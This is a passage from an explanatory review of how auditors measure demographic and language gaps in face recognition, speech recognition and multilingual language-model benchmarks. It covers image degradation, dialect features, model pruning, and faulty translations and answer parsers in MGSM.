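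Missed matches became more common as the pictures were degraded, especially by blur and low resolution, and the gaps between groups widened. Missed matches were generally most common for Asian and Black women. Each degraded picture was an edited copy of the one in the database, so an unedited copy would have matched almost every time in any group. The widening gap therefore reflects almost entirely how susceptible each group was to errors from the degradation.

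False matches were most common when pictures were close to their original quality. They became rarer with degradation, and the gaps between groups narrowed. The paper's discussion contradicts these results by saying that false matches increase with degradation. Degradation lowers the similarity score the software gives any two pictures, so with a fixed threshold, more genuine pairs are missed and fewer pairs of different people pass. The study shows the group results only as curves, so the gaps can't be recalculated in percentage points or ratios.

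*Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) tested eight recognition systems, including a commercial one used in forensic work, on images of 4,991 synthetic people from 18 ancestry groups. The images ranged from passport photographs and everyday scenes to degraded security-camera stills and simulated video, and the systems made 689,484 comparisons. The groups hardly differed on passport photographs. On stills and video, South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces had two to three times the average rate of false matches, and European faces had almost none.

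False-match gaps narrowed as images degraded in the 2025 study but were larger on poor images in this one. The threshold probably accounts for much of the disagreement, because Geradts reset it for each type of image so that 1 in 1,000 comparisons of different people always passed. Suppose a system makes 1 false match per 1,000 comparisons for group A and 3 for group B on sharp pictures, and blur reduces these rates to 0.1 and 0.4. The gap shrinks from 2 to 0.3. If the operator then lowers the threshold until the average is back at 2 per 1,000, and the ratio between the groups holds, the rates become 0.8 and 3.2 and the gap grows to 2.4, with the same software and pictures. Auditors should therefore test with the threshold policy that the police or laboratory uses.

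The evidence that degradation caused the larger gaps in Geradts's study is also weaker than it first appears. The security-camera stills were degraded copies of the everyday scenes, so comparing those two sets provides the equal-corruption test. For the commercial system, the worst-off group's false match rate was 3.7 times the average on the undamaged scenes and 3.4 times the average on the stills. Most of the change occurred between the passport photographs and the everyday scenes, before any blur was added.

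Another of Geradts's measures did worsen with degradation. Forensic experts report a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a score is if two pictures show the same person than if they show different people. Converting scores to likelihood ratios in the same way for everyone overstated the evidence for some groups relative to others. For the commercial system, the most and least overstated groups differed by a factor of about 2.6 on the undamaged scenes and 7.4 on the stills. Averaged over systems, the factor rose less, from about 3.9 to 4.9.

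The faces may contribute to these gaps. Geradts discarded 70% of the West African candidates from one image generator as near-duplicates of other faces, compared with 26% of the Northern European candidates. Faces that look too alike are easier for any recogniser to confuse. With a second generator, the group differences in likelihood ratios were roughly half as large. The bias had the same general direction in two sets of real faces, but its size was similar in one and much smaller in the other. The 2025 study had no such check, so the size of its gaps is less certain than their direction.

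### The same rate of typing errors in different languages

The equivalent for text is to add typing errors at the same rate for every group. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests 18 language models from three families this way in 12 languages. A program imitates slips on each language's keyboard, such as hitting a neighbouring key or swapping two letters typed by different hands. The table gives average scores for Bengali and English with no typing errors and with one error per ten words.

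| Model family | Language | Clean score | Score with errors | Loss (points) | Loss (% of clean score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Bengali | 47.3 | 42.3 | 5.0 | 10.6% |
| Gemma | English | 56.4 | 57.5 | −1.1 | −2.0% |
| Qwen | Bengali | 38.3 | 31.6 | 6.7 | 17.5% |
| Qwen | English | 62.3 | 58.8 | 3.5 | 5.6% |
| OLMo | Bengali | 20.3 | 19.1 | 1.2 | 5.9% |
| OLMo | English | 57.5 | 55.8 | 1.7 | 3.0% |

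Typing errors lower Gemma's and Qwen's scores more in Bengali than in English, whether the loss is measured in points or as a percentage. OLMo, which was trained mainly on English text, loses a larger percentage of its score in Bengali but more points in English. Its Bengali score was already so low that typing errors could not lower it much further. A small *d* is therefore reassuring only if the error on clean text is also small.

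The languages' averages may also cover different tasks, because Zhao and colleagues included any language covered by at least three of their datasets. Typing errors did much more damage to mathematical reasoning than to simple questions about whether one sentence follows from another, so a language tested on more mathematics would look more susceptible for that reason alone.

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, compared groups within one language. They added typing errors, stray spaces and other changes to patients' messages, then asked four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician or have tests. With stray spaces added, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. Because this gap was measured on corrupted messages, it includes any gap that already existed as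 well as any effect of the spaces. In simulated conversations, they found that gaps in accuracy after such changes tended to have existed before them.

### How far equal corruption is really equal

Artificial errors may differ from real ones. Zhao and colleagues compared their artificial typing errors with real errors corrected in Wikipedia's edit history, using one model and four languages. With one error for every ten words, the model's mathematics scores were almost the same, at 53.8 with artificial errors and 53.3 with real ones. With seven errors for every ten words, the scores were 38.8 with artificial errors and 16.4 with real ones. Some Wikipedia edits replace a word with one of a different meaning, which may explain part of the difference, but tests with many artificial errors could still underestimate the effect of real ones. Realism can also vary by group. People judged the artificial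 errors more natural than random ones in most languages, but not in Arabic.

An editing program that darkens a finished photograph changes every pixel by the same rule. A dim room affects the photograph earlier, when the camera sets its exposure, and may leave less detail in a dark-skinned face than in a light-skinned one. An audit that only darkens finished photographs could therefore miss a difference in error rates between groups when photographs are taken in dim rooms.

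Adding noise at the same signal-to-noise ratio doesn't guarantee the same loss of information. If auditors set the noise by the average power of the whole recording, a speaker who pauses for half of it gets only half as much noise power as someone who talks continuously at the same volume, because the pauses lower the average. Silence and masking set as a percentage of a recording's length also last longer in longer recordings. Shah and colleagues partly address such differences by adjusting their results for an estimate of speech quality.

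Recordings treated as clean rarely have equal amounts of background noise. Herron and colleagues found some Fair-Speech recordings so noisy that they removed all those with a signal-to-noise ratio below 10 decibels. Suppose one recording starts at 10 decibels and another at 30, and auditors add noise at 10 decibels to both. The noise in the first doubles, which lowers its ratio to about 7 decibels, while the second ends up just under 10. If one group has more recordings like the first, that group is exposed to more noise in a test designed to make exposure equal. Natural noise does not seem to explain the ethnicity gaps in Fair-Speech, since adjusting for it raised the ratio between groups by 15% on average in *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026). But that result concerns the original gaps and does not show that adding the same noise to every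 recording makes exposure equal.

Some damaged inputs may also drop out of the results. With its default settings, the commercial system in Geradts's study found no face in 22% of the images, mostly small faces in stills and video. Leaving those images out would remove many of the hardest cases, possibly more from one group than another. The 2025 study set its software to process every picture, even if it detected no face. Auditors can count an undetected face as a missed match, or at least report the number for each group.

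Most importantly, these tests give every group a corrupted share that the auditors chose, so they reveal nothing about how often each group meets the corruption in real life. The results for Qwen3-1.7B give *a* and *d* for Indian and US accents, but the gap in use also depends on *p*:

| Share of noisy recordings, Indian accent | Share of noisy recordings, US accent | WER, Indian accent | WER, US accent | Gap (points) |
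|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 7.8% | 6.1% | 1.7 |
| 20% | 20% | 8.5% | 6.1% | 2.4 |
| 40% | 20% | 9.2% | 6.1% | 3.1 |

To find out which row applies, a company would have to measure the noise in its own users' recordings.

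## Tests that match or adjust natural inputs

Auditors can also make the comparison between groups fairer without altering people's photographs and recordings. In matching, they compare only inputs with similar recorded characteristics, such as brightness or length. In statistical adjustment, they keep every input, use regression to estimate how much each characteristic changes the error rate, and subtract that effect. Neither method requires artificial damage to resemble real damage, but both can give wrong results if an unrecorded factor causes both corruption and errors.

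Matching the share of blurred photographs across groups distinguishes the two audits. In the exposure audit, sampling group B's photographs so that 10% are blurred, as in group A, would close the gap. In the susceptibility audit, the groups already have the same share of blurred photographs, so matching would leave the gap at 8 points. Keeping only sharp photographs would not distinguish the audits, because it hides the gap in both.

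### Identical phrases, different recordings

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. They matched 2,141 clips from each group on speaker age, speaker gender and clip length. The average word error rate (WER) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

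They then searched the interviews for phrases that both groups had used and found 206 matches, each five to eight words long and spoken by people of the same gender and similar age. On these phrases, the average WER was about 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers. The ratio between the groups was roughly the same on the full clips (1.8) and the phrases (2.0), which fits Koenecke and colleagues' description of the gap as equally large, but the difference fell from 16 percentage points to 10. Short phrases of common words are probably easier to transcribe for all speakers, so the 6-point fall does not measure the effect of vocabulary or grammar.

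Since the words were identical, the remaining gap must come from the sound. Koenecke and colleagues attribute it to pronunciation and rhythm, but the sound of a recording also depends on the equipment and the room. The Black speakers' interviews came from an archive of African American speech in the eastern United States, while the white speakers' interviews came from a separate Californian archive.

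| Site | Speakers | Recording | Dialect features per word | Median WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville, North Carolina | Black | Cassette, 2004 | 0.19 | 38% |
| Washington, DC | Black | Digital, 2016 | 0.09 | 31% |
| Rochester, New York | Black | Digital, 2016 | 0.05 | 20% |
| Sacramento, California | white | Digital, 2014 | not counted | 18% |
| Humboldt County, California | white | Digital, 2017 | not counted | 15% |

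Princeville has both the most dialect features and the only cassette recordings, so its high error rate could come from either. Washington's recordings were digital, and their median WER was still nearly twice as high as California's, so cassettes can't explain that gap.

Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, ran OpenAI's Whisper on the Princeville interview tapes and on 316 utterances by Princeville residents in a documentary film recorded with professional equipment. The WER was 56% on the tapes and 29% on the film. They call the problem "confounding by provenance" because both the language and the recording quality depend on where an interview comes from.

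The 27-point difference is large, but the film contains different sentences, and people may speak more carefully on camera. Li and colleagues also trained small text models on the transcripts from each site, and these models generally predicted Princeville's transcripts least well. This means that the town's language differs from that of the other sites, as do its recordings. Recording the same conversation on cassette and on a digital device would separate the two effects.

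*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared speakers from one region who read the same list of words under the same recording conditions. Across four commercial systems, the average WER was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for Yakama speakers and 23% for ChicanX speakers. IBM's system, however, showed no gap between African American and white speakers. The comparison avoids the main weaknesses of the 2020 study, but its results date from 2022 and it has only four speakers per group, far below the roughly 35 that Herron and colleagues recommend for detecting even a 10-point gap. The average 5-point gap between African American and white speakers is smaller than the 16-point gap in the 2020 study, but better-matched recordings may not be the reason, because reading single words is very different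 from conversation.

### Have newer systems closed the gap?

In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and late 2025 on eight datasets of English accents. In several datasets, all speakers read the same text, so the words match across accents. For each dataset, the researchers compared a standard accent (mainstream US or southern British) with the accent with the highest average word error rate.

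The average gap ranged from 9 points for Irish English to 26 points for Vietnamese-accented English. It declined reliably over time in only two datasets, and in one of those it grew again with the most recent releases. Some new systems were much worse than older ones. On one set of short sentences, the WER for speakers with a Nkore accent, from Uganda, was 65 points higher with a Meta model than with an earlier OpenAI model. Meta built its model to cover more than a thousand languages, so the comparison is weak evidence of progress, or the lack of it, within one company.

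Picking the worst accent and measuring its gap on the same data exaggerates the gap somewhat. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that larger models alone will remove these differences. Most of the accents belong to people who learned English as a second language, so the study does not update the comparison between Black and white Americans.

### Adjusting for noise

*Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (September 2026) provides more recent evidence on Black speakers, using Fair-Speech, the dataset of US speakers reading voice commands aloud. It estimates the signal-to-noise ratio of each recording, fits a line relating WER to that ratio, and compares ethnic groups on the errors that the line does not explain.

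Differences between ethnic groups remained in all 34 combinations of model and numerical precision. The ratio of the highest group's WER to the lowest group's rose in every combination, by an average of 15%. If noisier recordings alone explained the worst-served group's higher WER, the ratio should have fallen. The gap in percentage points may have changed by a different amount or not at all.

Fitting one line for everyone also assumes that noise harms all groups equally. Suppose two groups have equally noisy recordings, but each lost decibel adds 0.2 points to group A's WER and 0.6 to group B's. The adjustment would subtract the same amount from both groups and leave the gap unchanged, even though noise causes part of it. The Whisper result is therefore good evidence against unequal exposure to noise, but it does not rule out unequal susceptibility. Fitting a separate line for each group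 would test for unequal susceptibility. The signal-to-noise ratio also does not measure echo or distortion.

### Changing the model on unchanged recordings

Companies often shrink a model so that it runs on a phone or costs less to operate. One method, pruning, sets many of the model's weights to zero. The researchers pruned half the weights of the largest Whisper model and ran it again on the same recordings. The WER rose by 7.89 points for Black speakers and 0.43 for Asian speakers, and hardly changed for white speakers. The study's figures imply that the gap between Black and Asian speakers grew from about 6.7 points to 14.2.

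Because the audio did not change, pruning must have caused the increase. Such an increase can occur even if the pruned model treats the groups the same at the same level of corruption. Suppose pruning the model in the exposure audit raised the harm from blur for everyone, from 40 points to 60. The error rates would become 11% and 23%, and the gap would grow from 8 points to 12, because group B has more blurred photographs.

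Suppose pruning made the model more sensitive to some fault, equally for all speakers. For that explanation to hold here, the fault would have to be about 18 times as common in Black speakers' recordings as in Asian speakers' to produce their respective increases of 7.89 and 0.43 points. An ordinary recording problem is unlikely to be that uneven, but a feature of pronunciation could be.

The choice of which weights to remove may be part of the reason. The pruning program estimated which weights mattered least by running the model on 128 audiobook recordings, and weights that help with African American English may have appeared unimportant on those recordings. The researchers suggest varying the set of recordings to test a similar idea, but have not done so. About 61% of the increase for Black speakers came from words that the model left out.

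The effect depends on the method and the size of the model. A slower decoding method that considers several possible transcripts reduced the increase for Black speakers to 5.63 points. In the smallest Whisper model, pruning narrowed the ratio between groups because performance worsened proportionally more for the best-served group. Reducing the weights to 8-bit precision made little difference to any group in Fair-Speech. An audit of the full model may therefore not apply to the version that people use.

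### Matching the brightness of faces

The brightness study by Pangelinan and colleagues used a face matcher to score pairs of police mugshots of the same person. White women's scores were lower on average than African American women's. The researchers measured the gap as the distance between the two groups' score distributions, relative to their spread, and tried three ways of making the lighting more comparable.

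| Basis for choosing photographs | Pairs kept per group | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Equal difference in brightness between a person's two photographs | 10,000 | 24% |
| The same, keeping only the smallest differences | 1,000 | 47% |
| No face with a single peak in its brightness values, and at least one with three or more | 3,000 | 58% |
| Similar brightness patterns in a white woman's pair and a Black woman's pair | 1,000 | 31% |

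The 30–58% range that the researchers report comes from the best results of the three approaches. The largest reduction comes from a filter that keeps photographs that seem well lit in either group, without pairing white women's photographs with similar ones of Black women. This is like keeping only sharp photographs in the invented audits, which removes a gap whether it comes from exposure or susceptibility. The first approach does pair photographs across the groups, but its effect nearly doubles when the researchers keep only the most evenly lit pairs, so selection contributes there too.

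The study is therefore good evidence that lighting affects the gap, but it does not show whether white women were badly lit more often or whether bad lighting harmed their scores more. Unequal exposure to bad lighting is plausible, since among white women's photographs with a single brightness peak, 40% had nearly white pixels over at least a quarter of the facial skin, which hides detail. The reduction was measured in scores, and the gap in error rates could shrink by more or less depending on the match threshold.

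*Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (Wu, Albiero and colleagues, 2022) had already compared false matches in the same collection of mugshots. The average brightness of facial skin, on a scale from 0 to 255, was 144 for African American women and 191 for white women. The table shows false matches per 10,000 comparisons of different women when both photographs were in the middle 70% of the brightness range.

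| Matcher | African American women | White women |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, a published method | 32.7 | 3.6 |
| A commercial matcher | 2.6 | 5.3 |

The middle band is wide, so African American women's photographs were probably still darker within it. But the two matchers ranked the groups in opposite orders on the same photographs, so the photographs alone can't explain the gaps. The matchers must differ in how they handle the two groups.

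Matching on face brightness also has a conceptual problem, because brightness depends on skin colour as well as light. A matched sample may over-represent Black women who have lighter skin or were lit more strongly. Auditors who want to equalise the lighting should measure the light itself. These mugshots have a plain grey background, whose brightness might serve as a rough measure of the light.

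### Pauses in speech

The same problem arises in speech when the recorded characteristic belongs to the speaker. Whisper can invent words during silence, which is a particular concern for people with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke, because they tend to pause longer.

Suppose Whisper invents a phrase in 1% of recordings with short pauses and 5% of recordings with long ones, whether or not the speaker has aphasia. If long pauses occur in 10% of recordings of people without aphasia and 60% of recordings of people with it, Whisper will invent phrases in 1.4% of the first group's recordings and 3.4% of the second's. Matching the recordings on pause length would remove the whole gap, so the gap counts as unequal exposure in the formula.

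A developer could remove silence before transcription or train the model to output no text during silence, so people with aphasia don't need to pause less. The invented phrases would still harm these speakers even though the gap disappears after matching, so auditors should report the unmatched rates too.

### Is a dialect a corruption?

This problem is sharper for dialect. African American English has its own rules of pronunciation and grammar, and *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) measures how two of its features relate to speech recognition errors. Speakers can leave out "is" or "are", as in "she happy", but only in the present tense and where standard English allows a contraction such as "she's". They can also shorten a group of consonants at the end of a word, so that "test" sounds like "tes".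 The study covers 10,036 utterances by 223 African American speakers and five openly available recognisers.

Utterances with a missing "is" or "are" had a WER 9.7 to 13.6 points higher than utterances that included the word. Shortened consonants mainly affected the transcription of the word they occurred in. They raised an utterance's WER by at most 3.2 points, and for four of the five systems this effect was not significant when each utterance counted only once. When the two features occurred together, their effects were roughly additive, although the data are also consistent with a combined effect about 8 points smaller or 4 points larger than the sum.

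The contrast between the two features may be smaller than it looks. Software decided which consonants speakers had shortened, and when two people coded 2,714 of the same words by ear, they agreed on only 60%. People checked the missing words from the transcripts, which is much easier. Random errors in the consonant labels would usually weaken an association.

Scoring could also inflate the effect of the missing word. If someone says a ten-word sentence without "is" and the recogniser inserts it, the insertion adds 10 points to the sentence's WER, although a reader would still understand the transcript. Such insertions are unlikely to explain the whole effect, because two of the systems ran without a separate language model to fill in expected words, and their WERs still rose by 11 and 13 points.

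A feature that causes many errors in some sentences may still explain little of a group's average error rate. In a sample of 150 clips of Black speakers that Koenecke and colleagues coded by hand, a clip averaged 47 words and contained 3.5 features of African American pronunciation but only 0.5 of its grammar. Even if every grammatical feature caused two errors, this would add only about 2 points to the WER, so grammar probably accounts for little of the 16-point gap. Comparing identical phrases could not have tested this, because phrases with the same words also have the same grammar.

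Evidence on particular sounds is also limited. Scott and colleagues conclude that vowel differences drive the errors. But Apple's transcripts of African American speakers contained 1,854 errors, and errors coincided with the two vowel features they highlight, or with shortened consonants, only 13 times.

Calling a feature a corruption is questionable even where it causes errors. "She happy" is a complete sentence, not a speaker's mistake, whereas a blurred photograph is a degraded version of a sharp original. Mojarad and Tang warn that systems trained mostly on mainstream English may treat such features as noise instead of legitimate variants. Scott and colleagues similarly suggest that developers model different pronunciations separately.

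The label also affects the remedy. Suppose a recogniser has a WER of 22% on sentences that omit "is", which make up a quarter of group B's speech and none of group A's, and 10% on all other sentences. If all sentences have the same length, the error rate is 13% for group B and 10% for group A. An auditor who calls the missing word a corruption will attribute the 3-point gap to unequal exposure. The usual remedy for that is better inputs, which here would mean asking people to speak differently. Research that Mojarad and Tang cite found that African Americans already change how they speak so that recognisers will understand them. An auditor who counts these sentences as ordinary clean speech will attribute the same gap to clean error, *a*, and recommend a better model.

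It seems better to reserve the term "exposure to a corruption" for faults such as noise or echo, which have a clean version, and to report dialect features as a breakdown of the clean error. The formula does work with any recorded feature, whether or not it is a defect, and measuring features one at a time can also help developers decide which speech to collect for training. These are good reasons to record dialect, but they don't require counting it as exposure to a corruption.

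Overlap is another reason for doing this. If nobody in group A leaves out "is", there is no data on how the recogniser handles such sentences from that group, so the auditor can't compare the groups' susceptibility to the feature. Shortened consonants are easier to compare because many English speakers use them. In Scott and colleagues' word list, white speakers shortened slightly more consonants per person (8.75) than African American speakers did (8.0).

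### The same question in two dialects

Researchers can test text-based language models by writing each question in both standard English and another dialect. Each question then serves as its own comparison, provided that the rewriting is natural and keeps the meaning. Speakers of the dialect are best placed to check this. The test measures how much the dialect changes a model's accuracy, but not how often people write to the model in that dialect.

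Keeping only the questions that the model answers correctly in standard English excludes answers that a dialect can't harm because they were already wrong. It also exaggerates the drop in accuracy, because some of the correct answers were lucky.

Suppose a model always answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets another 400 right half the time, and never gets the last 100 right. It scores about 70% in standard English and, if dialect makes no difference, about 70% in dialect too. Suppose researchers then keep only the 700 questions it answered correctly in standard English, which are the 500 reliable ones and 200 of the uncertain ones. In dialect, the model will answer all 500 reliable questions and about 100 of the 200 uncertain ones correctly, or about 86% of the 700. The score seems to have fallen from 100% to 86%, even though dialect had no effect.

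The researchers also dropped the 300 questions that would correct the mistake. The model would answer about 100 of them correctly in dialect, which balances the apparent loss.

This selection would exaggerate a real effect in the same way. If dialect lowered the chance of a correct answer on the uncertain questions from 50% to 40%, the true drop would be 4 points, but the selected questions would show a drop of 17 points. The size of the error also depends on how many questions a model is unsure about, so the selection could make one model look more biased than another when they differ only in how consistent their answers are.

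The simplest solution is to keep every question and compare the two overall scores. If researchers need the selected set, they can ask those questions again in standard English, preferably slightly reworded. In the example without a real effect, the second standard English score would also be about 86%, correctly giving no difference from the dialect score.

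## Tests that repair faulty inputs and scoring

A third kind of test removes the corruption and measures how much the gap shrinks. In each of the two invented audits, replacing every blurred photograph with a sharp one of the same person would close the gap, with 40 fewer errors for group A and 120 fewer for group B.

The audits differ in how many photographs need replacing. In the exposure audit, the auditors replace 100 photographs in group A and 300 in group B, and 40% of the replacements in each group correct an error. In the susceptibility audit, they replace 200 in each group, and 20% of the replacements in A and 60% in B correct an error. Auditors who repair inputs therefore need to count the repairs in each group as well as measure the change in the gap.

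### A maths test in eleven languages

The groups can also be languages. MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math) consists of 250 English word problems and professional translations of them into ten other languages. The maths is meant to be the same in every language, so researchers often take a lower score in one language as a sign that a model reasons less well in it.

In the Google study *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) ran 11 models on MGSM. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. Most models did worse in French than in Swahili, even though they have plenty of French text to learn from. This led the researchers to check the test itself, and they found two faults.

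One fault was mistranslation. In one English question, a glass costs $5 but "every second glass" costs 60% of that price. The German version has "each additional glass" instead, so ten glasses would cost $32 rather than $40. Another German question asks how many girls are in the girl scouts, when the original asks how many are not.

The other fault was in the answer reader, the program that extracts a number from the model's response and compares it with the reference answer. A widely used version from the website Kaggle deletes commas and treats a full stop as a decimal point, so it reads "2.000", a format used in French for two thousand, as 2. The researchers' replacement takes the last number in the response, drops two final zeros if they follow a comma or full stop, as in a price, and then removes all spaces, commas and full stops. Dropping the zeros is safe here because every MGSM answer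 is a whole number.

They scored GPT-5 with every combination of old and new questions and readers:

| Questions | Answer reader | English | French | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 97.6% | 80.0% | 17.6 |
| Original | Improved | 97.6% | 90.0% | 7.6 |
| Repaired | Original | 99.6% | 88.0% | 11.6 |
| Repaired | Improved | 99.6% | 98.4% | 1.2 |

Reading the answers correctly recovered 10.0 points in French, and repairing the questions then recovered another 8.4. English gained 2.0 points because some of the original questions were ambiguous or wrong. The sum is:

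17.6 − 10.0 − 8.4 + 2.0 = 1.2

The remaining gap is three questions out of 250. Because English also improved, repairing the questions narrowed the gap by 6.4 points, not 8.4.

### Bad questions and misread answers

The misread answers are an example of differential misclassification of the outcome. On the original questions, GPT-5 scored 244 right answers in English with both the old and new readers. In French, it scored 200 with the old reader and 225 with the new one. Scoring alone produced the 25 extra errors in French.

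The faulty questions are at least partly a case of unequal exposure. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) reports that the repair changed 22 questions in English (8.8%), 45 in French (18.0%) and 52 in Telugu (20.8%). With the improved reader, GPT-5 gained a net 5 right answers in English and 21 in French from these changes, or 23% and 47% of the changed questions. If we treat every changed question as corrupted, the difference in exposure accounts for 2.1 of the 6.4 points with English as the reference group, and 4.3 with French.

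The rest probably isn't evidence that GPT-5 copes worse with faulty French, even though it looks like a difference in susceptibility. The label "changed" covers many questions that were only made clearer and others in which a wrong number was corrected, so the French faults may have been more serious. The calculation also assumes that results on unchanged questions stayed the same, although GPT-5 answered each version of the test only once.

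Mistranslation can also change a question's right answer, whereas blurring a photograph doesn't change who is in it. A mistranslation that changes the answer can equally be described as a wrong reference answer. MGSM's translation errors are specific to the benchmark, and French speakers who write their own questions don't encounter them, so exposure to these errors is not evidence about the inputs that GPT-5 receives from those speakers.

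Scoring programs can fail to read answers far more often in some languages than in others, even when translation faults are about equally common. *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (Swastik R, 2026) used software to translate 980 illustrated science and maths questions into six Indian languages. Automatic checks flagged possible faults in about 24% of the questions in each language. For one model, Aya-Vision-8B, the scoring program found no answer in 9.1% of responses in English, 21.9% in Indo-Aryan languages such as Hindi, and 54.3% in Dravidian languages such as Tamil.

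When unreadable responses were counted as wrong, Aya-Vision-8B was 13.2 points less accurate in the Dravidian languages than in the Indo-Aryan ones. Excluding them, or giving them the credit that guessing would earn, reduced the gap to between 4.1 and 6.2 points. If about 40% of the unreadable responses were actually right, there would be no gap, but someone would have to read them to check.

Parsing failures also depend on the model. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a pattern-matching parser failed to read 97.6% of the smallest EuroLLM model's responses on one science test, but none of a larger EuroLLM model's. A parser that works for one model may therefore create an error gap in another.

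A more precise number parser can apply each language's own number format. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) does this when checking the numbers in a model's working and also converts digits from other scripts. But a model may write English-style numbers in a French response, and a strict French rule would then read "2,000" as 2. With either approach, it seems necessary to check a sample of responses by hand in each language.

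### How the order of repairs changes the result

For GPT-5 in French, the order of the two repairs hardly matters. Fixing the answer reader gains 10.0 points if done first and 10.4 if done second, while repairing the questions gains 8.0 if done first and 8.4 if done second. The order matters much more in Bengali, where models sometimes write their answers in Bengali digits, which the old reader did not match to the reference answers.

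| Questions | Answer reader | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Bengali | Gemma 3 12B, Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 90.4% | 74.0% |
| Original | Improved | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| Repaired | Original | 91.6% | 70.4% |
| Repaired | Improved | 98.8% | 85.6% |

Either repair alone raises Gemini's score by 1.2 points, but both together raise it by 8.4, so whichever repair comes second seems to add 7.2 points. Unlike the remedies in the example with cameras and retraining, which overlapped, these repairs depend on each other, because a model gets credit only if the question is sound and the program can read the answer.

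Repairing the questions lowered Gemma's score by 3.6 points with the old reader but raised it by 4.8 points with the improved reader. A team that used only the old reader might have concluded that the new translations were worse.

The reader's fault lowered scores more on the repaired Bengali questions than on the originals for 9 of the 11 models. This may be because the new translations contain more Bengali digits, which models then copy into their answers, but Peter and colleagues did not test this. The difference is visible because they published all four scores for every model and language, rather than a single figure for each repair.

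### Repairing only what the models got wrong

Peter and colleagues looked for faulty translations by running several models on each question. When most of the strong models failed, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate the question again, checked that the facts were unchanged, and tested whether models could now solve it. If not, they repeated the process or reworded the English original.

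Rewriting only the questions that strong models fail takes much less work than checking every question by hand, but it can bias the result. Suppose ten correctly translated French questions contain an idiom that French speakers understand and models don't. The strong models fail, and the team rewrites the questions until the models pass. The French score rises by 4 points, even though the models' weakness was real. The team applies the same procedure to English, but a language with more failures gets more rewriting.

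It also misses faults that do not cause errors. One German question had "Thursday" where the English had "Tuesday", but most models inferred the intended day and answered correctly. The researchers found this fault only by reading the question. A translation that accidentally made a question easier would be even less likely to attract attention.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they use a third test to settle disagreements between two others. In *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay for the simultaneous detection of Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, rechecking only the disputed specimens raised the new test's measured sensitivity for another bacterium from 91% to 100% and its measured specificity from 96% to 100%. Specimens that both tests got wrong in the same way would not have been rechecked. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory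 Panel*, researchers also retested only disputed specimens, but they said that this could not establish which result was correct and kept the original classifications.

One safeguard is to repair every question, or at least a random sample that includes questions the models got right. *Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) retranslated whole benchmarks into up to eight European languages. Scores rose by an average of 0.9 to 3.4 points, depending on the benchmark. These gains are smaller than the French gain on MGSM, but the tests, languages and models were different.

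Yukhymenko and colleagues treat the higher scores as further evidence of better translations, which is a little circular. They point out that a bad translation can reveal the right answer, for example when an adjective's gender ending matches only one of the options, and fixing that fault should lower the score. Bilingual reviewers who don't know how the models performed would be better judges of translation quality.

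Repairing the answer reader avoids most of this difficulty because the repair applies to every response and doesn't change the questions. For GPT-5 in French, the 10 points from repairing the reader are therefore more reliable than the 8.4 points from repairing the questions.

### Gaps that remained after the repairs

The repairs nearly closed the gaps for the strongest models, but not for several smaller ones:

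| Model | Language | Gap with English before (points) | Gap after both repairs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | French | 17.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | Telugu | 17.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Swahili | 13.2 | 12.0 |
| GPT OSS 20B | Swahili | 22.0 | 18.4 |

GPT-5 in French and GPT-5 Nano in Telugu began with the same gap, but after repairs less than a tenth of it remained for GPT-5 and more than two-fifths for GPT-5 Nano. Peter and colleagues suggest that weaker models may have limited ability to reason across languages or may have seen too little text in some of them. Larger models answered the repaired Telugu and Swahili questions almost perfectly, so bad questions are unlikely to explain the remaining gap.

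Smaller models can have very large gaps. *AdaMame* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2026) used the repaired questions to test a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Given four attempts at each question, the model solved 91.2% in English, 70.4% in French and 3.2% in Swahili. Further training on reasoning in five other languages raised the Swahili score to only 15.6%.

Comparing models on the same questions can also limit how much of a language gap bad translation could explain. In *MGSM-Pro* (2026), which covers some languages that MGSM lacks, Qwen 3 32B scored 19.8% in Igbo and the newer Qwen 3.5 27B scored 73.8%. Most of the questions were therefore answerable as written, so bad translation can't explain most of the older model's failures. The newer model scored 98.4% in English, and faulty questions could account for some of its 24.6-point gap.

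A closed gap on MGSM also doesn't mean that a model serves speakers of every language equally well. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) compared six versions of open models on a harder translated maths test. Their rankings closely followed those on an English maths test (correlation 0.94) but had almost no relation to users' ratings of the models in several languages (−0.09). Six models is a small sample, but the result makes sense, since someone can solve a word problem in a language without being able to write a good letter in it. In the same paper, when open models translated passages into other languages and back, quality was high for widely used languages and collapsed for less common ones.

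### Estimating the harm from translation errors

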